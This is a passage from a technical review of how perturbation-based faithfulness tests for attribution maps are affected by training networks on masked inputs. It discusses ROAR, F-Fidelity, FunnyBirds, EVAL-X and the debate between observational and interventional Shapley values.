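Accuracy on intact images rose slightly for most networks, although the extra epochs alone might have caused this. For ResNet-50, the loss from deleting the worst patch shrank from 34.2 percentage points to 23.0, so training could correct about a third of the original loss.

Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining 23 points to missing information. Some of those points could be an artifact, because the measure uses the worst result from 16 patches. If each patch caused an unjustified error in 1% of images, independently of the others, about 15% of images would have at least one such patch. An average over all 16 patches would be less sensitive to these errors.

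The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, lost 23.5 points before the extra training, less than the ResNet, and 18.2 points after it, a smaller improvement than the ResNet's. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that transformers are less affected by blacked-out patches.

### Which attribution methods changed rank

Hesse and colleagues also ran the single-deletion test on the ResNet-50 without the extra training. The rankings of the 19 attribution methods with and without this training had a correlation of 0.89. The table gives the scores of some of these methods, with their ranks in brackets.

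| Attribution method | Original network | After matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 (joint 1st) | 0.236 (joint 2nd) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 (3rd) | 0.213 (4th) |
| Layer-CAM | 0.302 (4th) | 0.192 (6th) |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.261 (5th) | 0.255 (1st) |
| Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad | 0.220 (6th) | 0.102 (12th) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 (8th) | 0.196 (5th) |
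| Integrated gradients with squared SmoothGrad | 0.168 (12th) | 0.075 (13th) |

Grad-CAM and its variants lost about 0.11 each, whereas both versions of integrated gradients hardly changed. As a result, integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline moved from fifth place to first. The rough division into good and bad methods was much the same as without retraining.

The changes are larger than those between training runs. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the extra training with five seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.996 or more. However, if all five runs started from the same pre-trained weights, as their general procedure implies, the resulting networks would probably differ less than five trained from scratch. Brocki and Chung's results for FPA lack a check across seeds.

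As with FPA, each network had its own attribution maps, so a change in rank could come from the maps as well as from the test.

Hesse and colleagues tested five methods in both signed and unsigned versions. In all five pairs, the signed version improved relative to the unsigned one after matched training. For integrated gradients, the signed version's lead grew from 0.052 to 0.130 with a noise baseline and from 0.034 to 0.085 with a zero baseline. These results give some independent support to Brocki and Chung's finding that training on masked images favours signed maps, and they come from a test in which the map never determines the mask.

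Another experiment by Hesse and colleagues complicates Brocki and Chung's explanation, though. In an ordinary deletion test on the original ResNet-50, unsigned maps beat signed ones when each map was computed once, for the intact image. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the maps after every step, three signed methods improved and became the best. Signed maps may therefore score poorly on ordinary networks partly because they are out of date once much of the image is gone. However, recomputing a signed gradient map also makes it more useful for finding masks that exploit the network, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the map is more faithful.

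Squared SmoothGrad did badly in the single-deletion test both before and after matched training, although it was among the best methods in ROAR. Every mask in the single-deletion test is a square of the same size, so a method can't gain by producing compact masks. Its poor result is consistent with the suspicion that compactness explained part of its success in ROAR, but the two tests differ in many other ways.

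### Less dependence on the replacement value

Matched training seems to make the choice of replacement value less important. Hesse and colleagues repeated both the training and the test with random pixel values, and again with a heavy blur. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, respectively, with the ranking for zeros. In text, counterfactual training also removed nearly all differences between removal methods. Both results are what one would expect if the networks had learned to treat the replacement as a sign of missing content. Hesse and colleagues hid only one patch, which may also have kept the differences small from the start.

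### Exact matching or a wider range of masks

Matching the training and test masks exactly makes the test narrow. Each patch covers one sixteenth of the image, or 56 × 56 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. The score ignores how a map distributes importance within a patch, so two maps could disagree about every pixel of a dog's face and receive the same score.

Smaller patches help, but very small ones make it hard to tell methods apart. Hesse and colleagues found similar rankings with 4, 16 and 64 patches, with correlations of 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches and 0.90 between 16 and 64. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish reliably. Hiding a sixty-fourth of a picture usually changes the logit very little, so ordering the patches by how far the logit falls depends on tiny differences.

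Deleting one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs in different patches, and either dog is enough for a logit of 10. Deleting either one alone leaves the logit at 10, so both patches appear unimportant, but deleting both might lower it to 2. A map that highlights the two dogs would therefore score badly on this test, but would score well on one that masks several patches in succession.

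Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation because, in their view, any explanation short of the network itself is a simplification, and they see no single correct level of simplification. Their score suits explanations that treat each patch as contributing independently. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small regions, comes close to working that way, and its built-in explanations scored 0.797, compared with 0.255 for the best method on ResNet-50.

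Training and test masks can match exactly even when more than one patch is deleted. A tester could choose sets of patches at random in advance, delete the same kinds of sets in training, and compare each fall in the logit with the total attribution of the deleted patches. Sixteen patches form 120 pairs, which is manageable, but they form 65,536 sets in total, which leaves far fewer training examples of each. Hesse and colleagues mask half of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so their network trains on about 40,000 images per epoch with any particular patch missing. If those masked images were spread evenly over all 65,536 sets, the network would train on about 10 images per set and would have to generalise between sets.

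Masked fine-tuning depends almost entirely on such generalisation. A text of 24 tokens has nearly 17 million possible masks, and the explanation selects a few that may never have occurred in training. Training matches the test in how much of the text is hidden, but not in which words are hidden. For example, if explanations usually select adjectives, the test contains many texts with no adjectives, but random masking rarely hides every adjective in a long text. However, masked fine-tuning lets the tester follow an explanation down to single words and along the whole curve, and detect evidence that appears twice.

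## Tests on explanations whose quality is known in advance

Training on masked inputs changed how some explanation methods ranked, but for ordinary texts and photographs nobody knows which ranking is right. To check a perturbation test, researchers therefore need explanations whose correct ranking they already know. Zheng and colleagues produce them by adding noise to a good attribution map, and use them to compare older tests with their own, F-Fidelity.

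### From plain fidelity to F-Fidelity

Suppose an input has *n* features and the explanation consists of the *s* features with the highest scores. Plain fidelity consists of two measures:

Fid⁺ = intact accuracy − accuracy after removing the top *s* features

Fid⁻ = intact accuracy − accuracy after removing the other *n* − *s* features

A good explanation has a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ computed for explanations of every size contain the same information as the MIF and LIF accuracy curves, respectively.

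R-Fidelity (robust fidelity) removes less. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, developed it for networks that classify graphs. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules, the group of atoms thought to make a molecule mutagenic has only two bonds. To compute Fid⁻, the tester has to run the network on this fragment alone, which looks nothing like a whole molecule. The researchers ruled out retraining because testers usually have to treat the network as a black box. Instead, they removed a random part of the features in question:

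RFid⁺ = intact accuracy − mean accuracy after removing a random share α⁺ of the top *s* features

RFid⁻ = intact accuracy − mean accuracy after removing a random share α⁻ of the other *n* − *s* features

If both shares are 1, these are the plain measures again.

F-Fidelity uses the same two formulas, but adds fine-tuning and a limit on how much the tester can remove:

1. Copy the trained network and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random features removed, up to a share β of each input.
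2. Select the *s* features that the explanation scores highest.
3. Remove a random share α of them, but never more than β*n* features. Separately, do the same with the remaining features.
4. Record how often the fine-tuned copy classifies the result correctly, averaged over many random draws.

The limit in step 3 amounts to setting

α⁺ = min(α, β*n* / *s*)

α⁻ = min(α, β*n* / (*n* − *s*))

Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.1, and use 50 random draws. CIFAR-100 images have 1,024 pixels, so F-Fidelity removes at most 102 at a time. If the explanation is the top 10% of pixels, it removes half of them, or 51. If the explanation is the top 30%, or 307 pixels, half would be 153, so the limit applies and F-Fidelity removes 102. Plain fidelity would remove all 307.

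When Zheng and colleagues set a random 10% of the pixels to zero, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy still reached 73.0%.

F-Fidelity uses the same copy of the network for every explanation method, whereas ROAR trains a separate network for each. Comparing two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

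### Adding noise to a good map

For each image, Zheng and colleagues computed a map with an established method and made five copies, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the scores. More noise should make the explanation worse, so the correct ranking of the six versions is known. Every test was applied to the same six versions, so any disagreement came from the tests and not from the maps.

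They ran each test with explanations covering 5% to 95% of the input, in steps of 5%, and combined the results into one score per version. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the test's ranking of the versions and the correct one. Under their sign convention, a perfect correlation is −1 when the test removes the most important features and 1 when it removes the least important. With six versions, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes a perfect −1 to −0.94.

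The table gives the correlations for removing the most important features first. Layer-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and ViT is a small vision transformer.

| Dataset, network and map | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Layer-CAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
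| CIFAR-100, ViT, squared SmoothGrad | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT, squared SmoothGrad | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, plain fidelity and ROAR ranked the versions almost backwards, generally giving noisier maps better scores. Only F-Fidelity had a clearly negative correlation, at −0.60, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. A random ordering of the six versions would score −0.60 or lower about one time in eight. With Layer-CAM, F-Fidelity's correlation was only −0.26.

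When the tests removed the least important pixels instead, all four ranked the versions perfectly in every row of the table, so plain fidelity needed no correction in this case.

The shape of the masks may explain the difference. Grad-CAM highlights a smooth region, and noise breaks it up into scattered pixels, which the ordinary ResNet handles badly. When the tester removes the pixels ranked most important, adding noise to the map reduces the loss of information but probably increases the artifact, so the two effects oppose each other. When the tester removes the pixels ranked least important, noise increases both. Plain fidelity then gives the right ranking, but partly because of the artifact.

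ROAR's failure needs another explanation, because its networks are trained on the scattered masks. In Song and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, retrained networks performed better with scattered holes than with compact ones. That difference should have favoured the clean Grad-CAM maps. Zheng and colleagues suspect that mask leakage and incomplete training caused the failure. Leakage would fit the pattern, because a clean map's mask can outline the object and noise blurs that outline.

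### Sensor readings and text

On sensor readings, the problem sometimes appeared when the tests removed the least important readings rather than the most important. One example is Boiler, a dataset for detecting mechanical faults. With an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, every test ranked the versions almost perfectly when it removed the most important readings. When the tests removed the least important, plain fidelity scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86, where 1 is perfect. With a convolutional network on the same data, plain fidelity scored 0.91, and R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity both scored 1.00.

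For text, plain fidelity already ranked the versions almost perfectly. An LSTM that classified film reviews lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy when 10% of the words were replaced with zeros. A transformer lost about 8 points. For the transformer, plain fidelity ranked two neighbouring versions in the wrong order when the most important words were removed.

Zheng and colleagues therefore advise testers to measure a network's accuracy on randomly masked inputs first, and to use F-Fidelity only if accuracy falls substantially. This check is sensible, but its result depends on the masking rate. A network that stays accurate with 10% of its input missing may still respond erratically when a plain test removes 80%.

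These results are consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that counterfactual training greatly changed the scores of text explanations. Artifacts can shift all the scores without changing their order, and versions of an explanation that differ by large amounts of noise are easier to rank than competing explanation methods.

### How much of the improvement comes from training

R-Fidelity requires no training, yet it tied with F-Fidelity in five of the table's seven rows, including both vision transformer rows. It also corrected one of plain fidelity's worst failures, which occurred with a convolutional network on PAM, a dataset for recognising human activities from body sensors. In the test that removes the most important readings, plain fidelity scored 0.78, while R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity both scored −1.00. In these cases, removing only a random part of the selected features was enough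 to recover the correct ranking.

F-Fidelity did better than R-Fidelity for the two Grad-CAM-type maps on CIFAR-100 and for the LSTM on Boiler. Even in these cases, training may not be the only reason, because F-Fidelity also limits removal to 10% of the input. Zheng and colleagues ran R-Fidelity with its recommended settings, so the two tests may have removed different amounts.

In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues applied the plain measures to the fine-tuned network, using squared SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100. The rankings were markedly better than those from the original network, and since only the network had changed, the improvement must come from training. F-Fidelity's rankings were better still.

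However, R-Fidelity already ranks those maps perfectly with the original network. Either ingredient helps in this case, and training isn't necessary. The same experiment with Grad-CAM would be a better test of the value of training, because R-Fidelity fails there.

### What a noise ranking can't detect

The noise design tests whether a measure can rank better and worse versions of one map, but testers usually want to compare different methods, which produce masks of different shapes and may make different kinds of mistakes. Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the vanilla gradient on Tiny-ImageNet. Grad-CAM had the better F-Fidelity scores: 0.229 against 0.202 for the most important pixels (higher is better) and 0.055 against 0.105 for the least important (lower is better). They take this as confirmation because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused. But a focused map can still highlight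 the wrong evidence, so the correct ranking of the two methods is unknown.

Adding noise to a map makes its masks less compact as well as less accurate. A test that merely favors compact masks, whatever they cover, would therefore rank a clean Grad-CAM map above its noisy copies and pass the check perfectly. A better design would make some of the worse versions by shifting the map sideways or using one from another image, as Brocki and Chung did for their control. These maps would be wrong but would still produce compact masks.

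The known ranking also depends on the original map being good. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of an image, adding noise may not make the map any worse, and a test that ranks the versions differently isn't necessarily mistaken. This could be one reason no test did well with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the images are tiny and Grad-CAM's maps are coarse.

The masks used in F-Fidelity's fine-tuning don't fully match its test masks. If the explanation is the top 20% of the pixels, the test removes half of the pixels in that area and none elsewhere. The training masks remove at most 10% of the pixels, spread over the whole image, so they rarely remove so much of one area.

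A tester can also check a measure with an explanation known to be wrong. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Poppi and colleagues built an absurd attribution map, called Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing measures. A measure that passes the noise check could still fail this one, because noise produces only one kind of bad map.

### Recovering the size of a coloured digit

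Zheng and colleagues also tested F-Fidelity on images where they knew how large the explanation should be. They used coloured handwritten digits, scaled to fill 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the picture. They then computed the F-Fidelity version of Fid⁺ for explanations of increasing size.

Suppose the digit fills 25% of the picture and the map ranks all its pixels first. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the test behaves as follows:

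- Up to an explanation size of 20%, the test removes half of the explanation, all of it from the digit. The score rises as the explanation grows.
- Between 20% and 25%, the limit holds removal at 10% of the picture, still all from the digit. The score stays level.
- Beyond 25%, the test removes the same number of pixels, but some are now background. At 50%, only about half of them belong to the digit, so the score falls.

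The score therefore starts to fall at the digit's size. If the tester changes β to 0.05, the level stretch begins at 10% but still ends at 25%. If the digit fills only 10% of the picture, the level stretch starts at the digit's size instead of ending there. In both cases, the endpoint that stays fixed when β changes gives the digit's size.

Zheng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assumed that the map ranks the features correctly, that features fall into groups of equal influence, and that the fine-tuned network gives correct outputs for every mask within the limit. In the experiment, the curves had flat stretches where expected, but they changed direction gradually.

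This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning was needed, since the experiment didn't include the original network. The experiment also counts only the digit's own pixels as the explanation, even though the empty space beside a "3" helps distinguish it from an "8".

### Birds with removable parts

Synthetic images can provide a known answer without noisy maps. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each a unique combination of parts chosen from four beaks, three kinds of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. A computer draws every bird with random lighting, viewpoint and background objects, giving 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

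The computer removes a beak by redrawing the scene without it, which leaves no grey square, blur or beak-shaped hole in the image. In half of the training images, Hesse and colleagues also removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, so the networks had trained on incomplete birds before the test.

They also changed the labels of the incomplete birds. If the remaining parts fit three species, the training target is one third for each. When the species are equally common, this equals the probability of each species given the visible parts. FPA keeps the original label, so the network has to learn these probabilities from many examples.

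The design gives two kinds of known answer. The first is which sets of parts are enough to identify a species, such as a beak and a tail. An accurate network must use at least one of these sets, and a good explanation should cover it. On a ResNet-50, signed integrated gradients covered 92% of the best-matching set on average, and Grad-CAM covered 80%. A map that highlighted the whole bird would cover 100%, so Hesse and colleagues also penalise maps that mark irrelevant parts as important.

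The second known answer is how far the species' logit falls when each part is removed. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts by this fall and correlate the ranking with the parts' attribution scores. They rescale the correlations to run from 0 to 1, but the table converts them back, so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

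| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Signed integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Unsigned integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

No map ranked the parts reliably. Grad-CAM was the best of these five on VGG-16 but not on the other two networks, so a ranking of methods on one network may not hold on another. When Hesse and colleagues trained some of the networks a second time, the correlations changed by up to 0.06, so the small differences on the ResNet-50 mean little.

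Signed integrated gradients beat the unsigned version on two of the three networks. Hesse and colleagues later found stronger support for signed maps on photographs, where the signed version did better in all five pairs under matched training.

The researchers conclude that either current methods find the important areas but poorly indicate how much each matters, or an attribution map is too simple to describe the network. The use of the logit may be part of the problem. If 50 species are chosen at random from the 2,592 possible combinations, a bird with one part missing still fits only one species about 92% of the time. In those cases, the correct probability stays at one whichever part is missing. Training rewards correct probabilities, so it does little to determine how far the logit falls when each part is missing. The five drops in the logit may therefore partly reflect chance effects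 of training, even though the network has seen many incomplete birds.

Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks for a related reason. Removing one part at a time assumes that the network treats each part separately, as a simplified network would, but the real one may not. The parts that are enough to identify a bird may also differ from the parts whose removal lowers the logit most. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that the explanation of an output that scores best on sufficiency can be the opposite of the one that scores best on comprehensiveness. It argues that measuring a requirement reliably doesn't show that it was the right requirement.

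Hesse and colleagues compared test procedures in 2024 and listed FunnyBirds as matching the training and test images, avoiding mask leakage and allowing comparisons between networks. Its weakness is that the images aren't natural. A generative network can paint over a part in a real photograph, but the result is only an estimate of what was behind it.

FunnyBirds also can't show how much training on incomplete birds improved the test, because every network was trained that way. Amara and colleagues did compare results before and after fine-tuning on their artificial graphs. Fine-tuning helped, but most of the correct rankings were still hard to tell from random ones.

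*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, masking is a valid test only for a model that saw masked text in training. The definition doesn't establish how much this training improves the test's accuracy. To measure that on FunnyBirds, a researcher could train a second network on complete birds only and check whether its responses to missing parts are further from the known probabilities than the first network's.

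## Whether the retrained network is still the one to be explained

Training on masked inputs changes a network's weights, so the network that a tester scores afterwards is no longer the original one. If a hospital keeps using the original, a clean test of the retrained version may reveal little about the explanations its doctors see. How serious this is depends on what becomes of the retrained network, and current practice differs:

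- A tester can fine-tune a copy of a deployed network and run the test on the copy, as Zheng and colleagues do in F-Fidelity.
- A tester can train a separate evaluator that never does the original task and only scores explanations. EVAL-X is the main example.
- A developer can train on masked inputs and then deploy that same network. Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning are meant for this.

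The objection applies to the fine-tuned copy and the separate evaluator. It doesn't apply to a network that its developer both tests and deploys.

### How far fine-tuning moves a network

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their extra training, which hides one of 16 patches in half of the images, could alter a network's behaviour. They therefore compared networks before and after it. Their measures included the average absolute difference in the probability of the correct class and the average absolute difference between Grad-CAM maps. For comparison, they calculated the same differences between two architectures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

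| Networks compared | Difference in probability | Difference in Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original and fine-tuned | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, original and fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Original ResNet-50 and original VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

Hesse and colleagues also picked channels at random from the last convolutional layer and found the images that activated each one most. These images were more or less the same before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that the fine-tuned networks still use very similar features.

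An average change of 0.049 could mean that every image's probability shifted by about 0.05, which would hardly matter, or that 2,450 of 50,000 probabilities went from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 and the rest stayed the same. Accuracy doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, or 400 images in 50,000, which could mean 400 corrected errors and no new ones, or 1,400 corrected errors and 1,000 new ones. The share of images whose predicted class changed would be more informative.

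The difference between two architectures is also a lenient baseline. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ in design, in starting weights and by 4.5 percentage points in accuracy, so almost any fine-tuned copy would look similar to its original by comparison. Even so, fine-tuning changed the ResNet's probabilities 37% as much as switching to VGG-16 would. A stricter comparison would use two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds. A copy fine-tuned for the same 30 epochs on intact images would be better still, because it would separate the effect of the masks from that of further training.

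A more basic problem is that two networks can agree on every intact image and still rely on different evidence. In the dataset with two identical features, the original network uses only the first copy and guesses when it is missing. Training with random masks often hides the first copy, so the network learns to answer from either one. Its outputs on complete inputs could stay the same, making the average difference in probability zero. But a map that assigns all the importance to the first copy is correct for the original network and wrong for the retrained one.

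The Grad-CAM comparison could detect such a shift if the two copies were in different parts of the picture. The small difference of 0.047 is therefore some evidence that the ResNet didn't start relying on a different region. This evidence is awkward because the comparison uses an attribution method to validate a test of attribution methods, and Grad-CAM is too coarse to show shifts within a region.

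The comparison does help explain why Grad-CAM scored lower on the ResNet-50 after fine-tuning, which the matched-training experiment left open. The cause could have been a change in the maps or in the network's responses to deleted patches. Since the maps changed little on average, the responses probably account for most of the drop. This isn't certain, because small changes in a map can reorder patches with nearly equal scores.

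None of this necessarily applies to FPA or masked fine-tuning, which hide far more of the input and so increase the training pressure on the network to use substitute evidence.

### A separate evaluator

The single-pixel code that Jethani and colleagues exposed in L2X with EVAL-X was an extreme case of a general problem. On handwritten digits, INVASE, which also trains its selector and classifier together, reached 93.1% accuracy with its own classifier but 50.3% when EVAL-X classified the same selected pixels. The accuracy of REAL-X, the replacement Jethani and colleagues propose, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its classifier on random masks, as EVAL-X does.

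In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. With their own classifiers, L2X and a variant called BASE-X were right about 75% of the time, but EVAL-X scored only 54.0% and 51.7% from the areas they selected, little better than guessing. REAL-X did best on EVAL-X. As a check that didn't rely on any network, two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays. REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

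However, Jethani and colleagues asked the radiologists whether the selected areas provided enough information for a diagnosis. That question concerns what an X-ray shows about the heart, rather than why a particular network flagged a particular patient, which a doctor may want to know.

Hase and colleagues raise the same point about EVAL-X. The evaluator is separate from the network that does the task, so its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to that network. For instance, suppose the deployed network in the two-feature example ignores A, the more informative feature, and outputs 0.60 when B is 1 and 0.40 when B is 0. A correct map of this network ranks B first.

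An ideal evaluator trained on labels gives the correct outputs from that example instead. When both features are 1, its output falls by only 0.031 at the first step under the correct map, but by 0.331 under a map that wrongly puts A first. The evaluator has no artifacts, yet it scores the wrong explanation higher because its outputs reflect the information in the data, most of which the deployed network doesn't use.

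One remedy is to train the evaluator on the deployed network's outputs instead of the labels, as Frye and colleagues did with their second model. Jethani and colleagues' definition of a good selection allows this, because it can refer to either the population or a trained model. In the example, such an evaluator outputs 0.60 for the complete input. Hiding A leaves that output unchanged, and hiding B lowers it to 0.516, so the correct map scores better. The tester must then trust that the evaluator imitates the network accurately.

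### True to the model or true to the data

Although the network ignores A, the output once B is hidden is 0.516 rather than 0.50, because A is still visible and gives information about B. When A is 1, B is 1 in 58% of cases, so the average output is 0.58 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.516.

Researchers disagree about whether A deserves credit for this hint, mostly in debates about Shapley values. The observational version fills in hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones. For the input where both features are 1, it gives A a score of 0.008 and B 0.092. The interventional version draws hidden values from the whole dataset, regardless of the visible features, and gives A zero and B 0.10. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions coincide only when the features are independent. They list Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as supporters of the interventional version, who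 argue that the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favor the observational version because interventional values depend on combinations of features that never occur in real data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model, since a feature the model never uses always scores zero, while observational values are true to the data and spread credit among features that contain the same information.

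Chen and colleagues illustrate how credit spreads between correlated features with the linear model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, where each feature has an average of zero and the input is 1 for all three. With independent features, the interventional and observational scores are both 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional scores stay the same, but the observational scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. In a model of mortality trained on survey data from 25,535 people, body mass index received credit in the observational version even though they had left it out of the model. They point out that this can be useful, because it may reveal that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded.

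They use a bank's loan decision to argue for being true to the model. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's interventional score, so no other ranking could do better. Still, the drop in predicted risk is the right criterion for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

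Their example in favor of explanations that are true to the data comes from cancer research. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from each group of correlated genes and ignore the others. They found more of the 40 genes with the observational ranking than with the interventional one. This matters to a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response, rather than which of several equivalent genes one model selected.

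A network trained on randomly masked inputs reflects the data more than it reflects the original network. Ideally, it learns the probability of the class given the visible features, which includes everything those features indicate about the hidden ones. An evaluator trained on the original network's outputs comes closer to the original network, but it still converges to the average of those outputs over data with the same visible features.

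This affects what counts as an artifact. In the dataset with two identical features, the original network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the first copy is hidden. By the observational standard, the entire fall is an artifact, because the second copy reveals the missing value and the output should not have changed. By the interventional standard, the fall correctly shows that the network relies on the first copy. A retrained network that keeps its accuracy at 90% has either lost an artifact or acquired a new source of evidence, and the tester cannot use measurements to decide between these descriptions without first choosing a standard.

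Chen and colleagues also found that the training method alone can spread credit among correlated features. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, interventional values recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while part of the observational calculation took six hours. Random masking probably has a similar effect on neural networks, because a network that may lose any feature must also learn from the features that can replace it. For such a network, an explanation that is true to the model also comes closer to being true to the data. This helps someone building a new network, but someone testing an existing one wants to avoid changing how it uses its features.

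Chen and colleagues' conclusions about linear models may not carry over to deep networks trained on photographs. A linear model applies the same coefficients to impossible inputs as to real ones, so its response to them is predictable. A deep network's response to impossible inputs depends partly on its random seed, so an explanation that is true to the model also reflects accidents of training.

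### Masks as part of the definition of faithfulness

Some researchers avoid the conflict by changing which network is deployed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* argues that tests on a retrained model cannot show whether explanations of the deployed model are faithful, so it proposes deploying the model that went through masked fine-tuning. Testers can then measure whether an explanation of that model is faithful, but a faithful explanation may not exist. The approach also requires a specific model, so it does not help with one already in use.

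The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, requires that the model was trained on perturbed inputs or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. Guide Labs calls this condition validity. The other condition, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of the perturbations to within a set tolerance.

Suppose an attribution gives a word a score of 2.0, and masking the word lowers the output logit by 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the score satisfies agreement. But if the model had never seen a mask token in training, the attribution would still not count as faithful, because the model's response to the mask would be arbitrary, and predicting that response correctly doesn't explain how the model uses words.

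Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition through its ordinary training. It learns to reconstruct texts in which each token is masked with a probability that varies between zero and one, so the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position". A word's score is the logit for the intact text minus the logit with that word masked. For single words, the score automatically agrees with the measured effect of masking because the two are the same quantity. Agreement becomes a real test when several words are masked together. If a text states the same fact twice, masking either statement may change nothing while masking both changes the answer.

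Guide Labs prefers masking during a model's initial training because fine-tuning has to restructure existing representations and therefore offers weaker guarantees. But masked fine-tuning passed a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs on most datasets, so the difference may be small in practice.

The validity condition is a sensible design rule, but as a definition it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Jain and colleagues' vision transformer handled dropped patches almost identically before and after training on them, yet under this definition only the retrained version could have a faithful attribution. Conversely, a model may train on masked inputs and still respond badly to the particular masks an explanation selects. The definition also does not single out one correct explanation across training runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself warns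 that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

### Developers, auditors and researchers

The decision is easiest for a developer who is still choosing a training recipe. If the developer trains the network on masked inputs and deploys that same network, the test measures the behaviour of the deployed network. Training this way usually causes little or no loss of accuracy. The developer should choose masks that cover the planned tests, and accept that the network may use more redundant evidence than one trained without masking.

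An auditor usually has to take the network as it is, and its weights may not be available for fine-tuning. The auditor needs to know how this network behaves, including its odd reactions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model performs on hypothetical cases, even ones far from real data. An auditor should therefore test the original network with several replacement values, and use attention masking or patch dropping where the architecture allows it.

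An auditor can still use a fine-tuned copy to check the original test. The auditor would compute the maps once, on the original network, and score them on both networks. If both tests rank the maps in the same order, artifacts that fine-tuning can remove probably didn't determine the result. If the orders differ, artifacts may have affected the original ranking, or the copy may have started to use other evidence. The auditor can't tell which from the rankings alone, so the copy's ranking shouldn't replace the original's.

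Researchers who compare explanation methods can choose the networks, since they want to know how the methods perform in general. They can test on a fine-tuned network if they also compute the maps on it. Their conclusion then applies to networks trained that way, and extending it to ordinary networks takes further evidence, such as the close agreement Hesse and colleagues found between their rankings with and without matched training. A separate evaluator like EVAL-X is better for finding which features contain information about the label, or for cases where the explanation method might be revealing the label through its choice of features.
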